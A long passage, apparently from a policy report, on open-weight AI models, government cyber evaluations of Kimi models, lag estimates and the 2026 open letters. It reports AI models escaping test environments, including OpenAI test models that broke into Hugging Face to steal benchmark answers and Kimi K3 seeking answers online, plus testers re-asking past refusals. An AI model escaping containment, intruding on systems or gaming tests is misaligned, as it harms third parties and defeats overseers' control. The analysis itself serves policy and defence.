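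People who wanted more openness complained that OpenAI had published too little. Experts told Goldman that the models were hardly "open", since the company kept its training data and methods secret. EleutherAI had released the data and code from its *Deep Ignorance* project along with the models. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, defended OpenAI's compromise as the best a company could do to be useful to the public without endangering its business. He noted that Meta and Mistral also withheld proprietary information.

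OpenAI had not trained the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because its earlier research suggested that such training could teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Safety researchers outside the company could therefore study whether reading a model's reasoning helps to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems. Both measures depended on outsiders having the weights, or at least wide access to the models, so they support the argument that open release can improve safety.

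### Common ground or a weak model

OpenAI did much of what Seger and colleagues had asked for in 2023. It studied what its model could do if other people modified it, and published the method so that other developers could use it. It then released the weights under a permissive licence, as supporters of open models wanted. Trump's officials, who opposed most AI regulation, also wanted tests for dangerous abilities. By mid-2025, many people on both sides of the regulation debate supported measuring what powerful models could do.

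But gpt-oss was an easy case. It was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI already sold access to, even when retrained, and similar Chinese models were free to download. Even MIRI had told NTIA the year before that weak models should be more open. A better test of common ground would be a model that a company badly wanted to publish but that failed the company's own evaluation. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and kept it closed, but this was not such a test, because OpenAI would almost certainly have kept its leading commercial product closed anyway.

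If the retrained gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI could have withheld the model, or released it on the grounds that Kimi K2 was nearly as dangerous and already public, so an American alternative would do little additional harm. Most safety advocates would have wanted it withheld, while people who thought America had to lead in open models might well have preferred a release. The actual release is therefore good evidence that the two camps agreed on how to test an open model, but weak evidence that they would accept the same decision after a bad result. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

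## What tests of Kimi models showed in 2026

OpenAI's gpt-oss was too weak to show whether people would agree about a dangerous open model. In 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published much stronger open models, called Kimi, and British and American government evaluators tested them, mostly for hacking ability. By the end of the year, it was much harder to say that the best models anyone could download could do little new harm, as Marks had said of Llama 2.

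The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, alongside other leading models. The seven models scored between 85.5 and 90.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but between 26.7 and 66.7 percent on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws. Because models that look almost equal in general can differ widely at hacking, hacking needs to be measured separately, and no single figure describes how far open models trail closed ones.

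### How Britain measured the gap in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it made its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gives an open model a set of tasks, looks for earlier closed models that did about as well, and counts the months between the releases.

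One set has 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in a program or attacking encryption. AISI rated 18 as manageable for a technical person with little security experience and 8 as work for someone with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

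The other test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, is closer to a real attack. The model starts with initial access and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier.

AISI concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on.

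The number of months an open model lags behind does not show how much weaker it is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so the gap in ability may have grown even though the gap in months had shrunk. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

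The open models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so they asked again. The open models were also cheaper: at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers who expect to fail many times, and equally help small companies search their own software for flaws.

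### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The company's *Kimi K3* page describes it as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when heavily compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory needed by the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The compatible hardware the page lists is a Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips.

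Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence. According to TechInformed, the licence lets other companies run the model on their own machines. But *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, called it restrictive.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hosted version of K3 and published their results on 23 July, before the weights were released, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and scores points for how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,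 study shows*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running the attacker's code on the target, while the top American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts.

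One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A company that monitors its network would probably detect the attacker during the nine failed attempts. If a company doesn't monitor its network, the attacker can keep trying, and at a 10 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time.

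The evaluators called K3 "significantly below" the leading models, which supporters of open release could fairly quote. But they tested the American models without their outer safeguards, to measure the models' full capabilities, and ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. For a malicious user, the practical difference between K3 and a closed service was therefore smaller than the gap between 32 and 76 percent suggests. NTIA's first condition for marginal risk depends on that difference.

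K3 was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of closed models, and those models refused to write exploits, K3 would have learned their coding skills but little of their hacking skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, refusals by closed models give the public some protection even from open models trained on their outputs, at least until a developer finds another way to teach hacking.

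### Different estimates of the lag

Estimates of how far open models trail closed models in general ability depend on the test and the method. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, K3 was 95 days behind.

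Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Mozilla estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. The report also cited an average lag of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate of the lag is longer than Raschka's.

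Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the trend in the gap depended on the test used. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the gap had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
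|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, for K3 | General ability, one index | 95 days |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | General ability, one index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Open models can seem to have caught up on an old test when they, like most models, simply score near the maximum. The researchers still thought that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, could do much of the coding and other work that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

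### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, the day Moonshot launched K3, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that the break-in was the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing disputed whose models people should use.

The intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed such files, and used them to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It gained wider control of that machine, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack involved many thousands of actions. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

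Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the attack. To work out what had happened, its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. They first tried closed models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, identified these as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave its systems. The model helped them finish in hours what they said would usually take days.

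Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for customers. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected the test environment to the outside. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took the answers.

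The incident is good evidence that safeguards on a closed service can hinder defenders during an emergency. It also shows that a defender's model can be much weaker than the attacker's and still be useful, because reading a record of an attack is easier than carrying one out. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through the simulated network attack, yet it helped to reconstruct a break-in by some of the most capable hacking models.

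The incident does not show that defenders in general need open weights. A closed provider can vet security teams in advance and relax its filters for them, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access afterwards. If Anthropic had already done so, the first attempt might have worked, though Hugging Face would still have had to send its secrets to another company during the attack. Hugging Face also had advantages that a hospital or a small firm might lack, including suitable hardware and staff who knew how to run a large model. Hugging Face profits from open models, so its conclusion deserves some caution, but it said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

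No human decided to attack Hugging Face, so the case cannot show whether criminals prefer open models or closed ones. Fortune (2026) described the attack as one of a small number of documented attacks by autonomous AI. Earlier that month, the security company Sysdig had reported what it considered the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by AI. There are far too few such cases to tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

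Safety advocates could still draw opposite lessons from the break-in by OpenAI's models. Keeping the weights secret had not kept the models under control, which supports danielms's view that the more urgent danger lies inside the leading laboratories. Open models have the same problem. Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. On the other hand, OpenAI's models were running with reduced refusals, much like an open model whose safeguards have been stripped, so the break-in showed what an equally strong public model could do for a hostile user. If AISI's estimate of the lag held, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol could appear around the turn of the year.

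### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers had begun to respond to this with more caution. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and planned to publish them about two weeks after launching the hosted version. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored higher than any other model at detecting exploitable flaws. The delay resembles the one Marks had proposed, though two weeks leaves little time to fix software.

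On 23 October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training across hundreds of subjects. During that training, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises mixed in with the coding exercises. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding work.

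Moonshot tested a Kimi model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to get its own code running on the target despite the usual protections.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
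| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. However, the extra training still raised the score by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have added without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The likely reason is the overlap between attack and defence, which had made Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering would work for hacking. Filtering biological material had worked better in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because a model can be useful for most purposes without knowing much about dangerous viruses.

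The comparison is also valuable because few developers publish one. Moonshot had to train a version with the hacking material to show what removing it achieved, and the precaution appeared to have only a modest effect. However, the test measured only the model as released. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could train it on hacking exercises. K3.1 Pro may also have kept much of the underlying knowledge, because it was built on K3 instead of being trained from scratch on filtered data.

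AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's stated aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber ...". According to Maier, the company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a kind of capability threshold, from a company not usually counted among safety advocates. But the threshold rises whenever a closed company releases a stronger model. It also doesn't distinguish between a closed model that its developer monitors and an open one that nobody can monitor.

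Moonshot may have had other motives. AsiaOne reported that about a week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. The company had reason to show that it was being careful, both to its own government and to its critics in Washington, where K3 had already set off a political fight.

### The gap in December 2026

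Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. AISI then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences and reported the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June and AISI used to represent that month's best closed models. No open model had reached that level before. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network.

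This puts the best open model four or five months behind in hacking, within the range AISI had estimated in July. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen. In July it was unclear whether open models would follow the jumps that closed models had made in the spring. By December one open model had done so, even though its developer had removed hacking material from its training.

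The gap in general ability was smaller. On 3 December, the day Dborin's straight line had reached zero, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when the weights came out, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

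The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out on 1 December and scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Users of open models who could not or would not use Chinese ones were therefore about six months behind the frontier, roughly twice as far behind as those who did.

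## The open letters of July 2026 and Washington's response

British and American evaluators published their first results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. By then, officials in Washington had spent a week discussing whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Over the next five days, technology companies, Anthropic's chief executive and employees of the leading AI laboratories published three statements about what the government should do. OpenAI signed a defence of open weights and, a few days later, supported a request for tools to slow AI down.

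### From Kimi K3 to the letters

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four measures to restrict Chinese open models in 2025, well before K3. The Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. Security officials considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese AI. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, a risk that few cloud providers would have taken. Colleagues who did not want to hold back innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a stronger case.

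David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, argued against restrictions as soon as K3 came out. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he called for "permissionless innovation" with targeted measures against particular risks. On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

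Others in the administration sounded much tougher. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Bessent also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models. On 24 July, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

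That day Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 179 signatories at first, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, and 235 when Willison (2026) summarised the dispute in *Open letters about AI development*. The companies were responding to a possible ban on Chinese models, but their letter did not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend. Anthropic did not, and Amodei explained why on Monday 27 July, the day K3's weights were due. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on Tuesday.

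### Where Amodei agreed with the letter

The signatories compared open weights with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. They argued that start-ups, universities and public institutions could build on published models without paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers with the weights would not depend on a single supplier. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". Amodei refused to sign, but he accepted some of these points in his reply on Anthropic's website.

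| Issue | Open letter, 24 July | Amodei, 27 July | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Prohibiting open weights is the wrong response | Anthropic has never asked for a ban, and stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers | Yes |
| Irreversibility | Developers lose control of released weights, and altered copies are hard to trace | Developers cannot withdraw weights and can hardly monitor or safeguard them | Yes, but they draw different conclusions |
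| Competition | Open weights lower costs and spread the gains from AI | They strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" | Mostly |
| Distillation | It is a normal technique, and targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful extraction | Targeted measures should stop industrial-scale distillation | On the remedy, but Amodei considers the problem more serious |
| Testing | Outside testing is valuable, and protections should follow "real and demonstrated harms" | Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through compulsory testing before release | No |
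| Defenders | Openness helps people find and fix flaws, and defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Broad access is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology | No |

The disagreement about testing depends on what counts as a demonstrated harm. If a failed test is enough, the signatories could accept most of what Amodei wants. If someone has to be harmed first, the evidence will come too late for the developer to withdraw the model. The signatories didn't specify which they meant, which probably made it easier for so many companies to sign the letter.

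The two texts mostly use different examples to discuss defence. The signatories wrote about cybersecurity, where many people can look for a flaw and repair it. Amodei wrote about pandemic viruses. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Both could be right about their own examples, but a developer releases one set of weights, which people can use for either purpose.

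Amodei opposed a ban because it would not address either of his two main fears. The greater was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has, perhaps in secret for its army and security services. Restricting what American businesses download would not prevent that, so he wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. A ban would not address that either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

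The same reasoning creates a difficulty for compulsory testing. Washington can make an American company test a model before publishing it, but it can't make Moonshot do so. If Moonshot publishes an untested model, the US government can do little more than restrict American companies' use of it, and Amodei had just dismissed such restrictions as useless against attackers. He recognised that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks out of self-interest. Until it does, compulsory testing would delay dangerous American models but not Chinese ones. Sacks had made a similar point about the approval process Anthropic proposed in June, under which the government could block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

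People also disagreed about how much K3 owed to distillation. Nathan Lambert thought it had contributed relatively little and credited Moonshot's engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. One user he quoted found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. This suggests that Claude's outputs were in the training data, but doesn't show how much they helped. If Lambert is right, a crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese developers less than Amodei hopes.

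### Who signed the two letters

*Pacing the Frontier*, which is much shorter than the companies' letter, warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention open weights. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

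*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. The signatories included many senior people.

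| Organisation | Open-weights letter | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Signed | Not a frontier laboratory |
| EleutherAI and Goodfire | Signed | Not frontier laboratories |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Company support; signed by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen |
| Google | Signed late | Signed by Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
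| Meta | Signed | Signed by chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Company support; signed by Amodei and several co-founders |

Organisations signed the open-weights letter for very different reasons. Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against AI regulation for years. EleutherAI had trained models to test whether removing dangerous material from the training data would make them safer, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Both depend on weights for their research. Interconnects AI, Lambert's publication, also signed. A signature therefore does not show that an organisation is accelerationist.

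Supporting both texts was consistent, because a person can want developers to publish today's models and also want governments to be able to slow the creation of much stronger ones. The two aims could conflict later, because an agreement to slow down would be harder to enforce if anyone could build on published weights close to the frontier.

The employees also disagreed about what they were asking for. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

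### Accusations of self-interest

Each side accused the other of citing principles to protect its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a free model of similar quality threatened their prices and their value to investors. Sacks based his charge of regulatory capture largely on this commercial interest. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

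The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI replied that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was an argument for a national framework rather than against openness. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already told Axios, in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. In his reply to the letter, Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal".

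These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A company can ask for sanctions on Chinese developers that it accuses of copying its models without asking for a ban on open weights. Brockman also spoke only for himself, and others at OpenAI may have had such conversations. But sanctions or a ban on hosting Chinese models would have removed the strongest open competitors from the American market, however the companies described their request.

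Supporters of the letter had interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, said in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese competition would put welcome pressure on prices. DoorDash signed while two House committees were investigating its use of Kimi. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, mocked Huang by saying he looked forward to Nvidia releasing CUDA, its proprietary programming software, as open source. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

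OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain, since open models compete with its main business. It may have wanted the government to interfere less in releases in general. In June, the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI had also needed to work closely with officials before releasing its own GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter committed no company to publishing anything. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of conviction, because it made the company a target when a vague endorsement would have been easy, though refusing also suited its commercial interest.

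### Dean Ball's argument that open weights slow progress

On 17 July, a week before the letter appeared, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and that he was surprised to see accelerationists so excited about them. Ball had earlier worked in the Trump administration, where he helped develop the support for open models in its AI strategy.

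He gave his reason in a single line, that open models deter spending on the data centres and equipment AI needs. In an essay on K3, Lambert explained the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

1. A laboratory spends billions of dollars on a model and expects to earn the money back by selling access.
2. Once a similar model is free to download, hosting companies compete to offer it cheaply, so the laboratory has to lower its prices or lose customers.
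3. Its profit margins shrink, leaving less money to invest in the next model.
4. Investors also expect lower profits in future, so the laboratory finds it harder to raise money.
5. With less money from both sources, the frontier advances more slowly.

A modest price cut can greatly reduce the money a laboratory has for research and new data centres. In an invented example, a laboratory earns $20 billion a year and spends $8 billion running its models, which leaves $12 billion. If competition forces it to cut prices by 30 percent and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $14 billion and only $6 billion is left. If the lower prices lead customers to use 50 percent more, revenue rises to $21 billion and running costs to $12 billion, which leaves $9 billion, still $3 billion less than before the cut.

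The evidence from K3 is mixed. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Mowshowitz called only modestly cheaper than the leading closed models. A model that large is expensive for anyone to run, so publishing the weights cannot push prices down very far. Investors seemed worried, however, as Google's shares fell 4.4 percent after the release and Nvidia's fell more than 2 percent. Nvidia's fall fits Ball's argument better than the view that open models are simply good for chip sales, though share prices move for many reasons.

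Ball's argument is only about how fast the frontier advances. Mowshowitz pointed out that open models spread AI through the economy faster, and that publishing a model can help other developers catch up. He still thought the loss of revenue would probably matter more if developers published every frontier model. Another X user, onusoz (2026), reposted Ball's argument with the sarcastic comment that nothing slows progress as much as sharing knowledge.

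Lambert agreed that open models slow the frontier laboratories, though he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies. But he thought the slowdown was good for society because businesses could adapt cheap models to their own work, fewer decisions would rest with a handful of companies, and people would have more time to deal with new capabilities. A safety advocate who wants slower progress could make the same case, while an accelerationist who accepts steps 1 to 5 has to choose between faster progress at the frontier and wider access to models.

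Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism". He argued that if nobody can profit from building a frontier model, governments will have to pay for it. He recalled that self-described accelerationists had lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models and give them away. Lambert thought this part of the argument was wrong. Private companies sometimes fund free software that supports their other products, as Google does with Android, although frontier models may cost too much for that to work.

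Ball and Lambert had both written in favour of open weights and both accepted that some models should stay closed, but they disagreed about how close models were to being too dangerous to publish. Ball thought he might accept open models as risky as K3, but believed the strongest ones were approaching that point. Lambert guessed that even publishing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos would have caused relatively minor harm at the time. However, he thought it safest for closed models to stay several months ahead, and saw serious risks in publishing a model far more capable than any other.

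### What safety advocates said

Mowshowitz strongly criticised the companies' letter but also opposed banning Chinese models. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10 percent, and the chance that it would prove a serious mistake at about 2 percent. He was willing to consider keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure, but he thought a ban on hosting them would drive business to competitors without achieving anything.

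In *AI #179 Part 2*, he objected to the letter on the grounds that the companies had applied the safety case for open-source software to model weights and ignored how the two differ. Like MIRI in 2024, he preferred giving researchers supervised access to a dangerous model over publishing it, though he admitted that the weights might still leak.

The policy writer Anton Leicht thought the companies were fighting an agenda that mostly did not exist, since nobody was trying to ban open source altogether. Officials were, however, discussing measures that would have kept American companies from using the best open models then available. Dave Kasten predicted that the US government would never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a hostile state, so the only question was whether open models would become that dangerous. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as roon thought that nobody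 could consistently expect AGI and support open source. Mowshowitz disagreed, because a person can support open weights up to a capability threshold and still expect much more dangerous AI.

Safety advocates were generally more positive about *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the future, partly because so many employees were willing to sign. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, said it read almost like "a call for help" from people who felt pressure to release products faster than they could control them.

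Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants frontier development to stop, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024. He complained that the signatories wrote about realising AI's potential without mentioning that it might kill everyone, and he doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain an AI able to improve itself. But he welcomed their admission that society might need to buy time. His criticism was about the speed of development and the danger of losing control, not about who holds the weights.

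### No ban, and a plan for disclosure

The New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had discussed tougher measures with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

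The protest probably mattered, but the government also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington in September, and people in the industry did not expect firm action before then. He came on 24 September, and no ban followed. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. A listing might not have stopped Americans from using Chinese weights. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is on the list, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in.

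In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the much milder idea of making companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powered its customer service agent. Airbnb said that it mostly used American models and ran its few Chinese ones through approved American providers. It was unclear whether the proposal had much support or would become a formal rule.

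Disclosure would tell customers which companies depend on Chinese technology and might shame some into switching. It would do little about attackers, who would not report what they use. It would also sort models by nationality rather than by danger. A company would have to disclose a small Qwen model that answers questions about holiday rentals, but not a far more capable American open model. Ball had predicted something similar in July, when he expected the government to discourage the use of Chinese models by making it legally risky, without banning them.

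Even this could be awkward to enforce. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models, were all Chinese.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on the same problem. They compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They argued that models would be even harder to remove because companies can modify and rename them, then build them into other products. They grouped their recommendations under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", and did not call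 for a ban in any of the headings.

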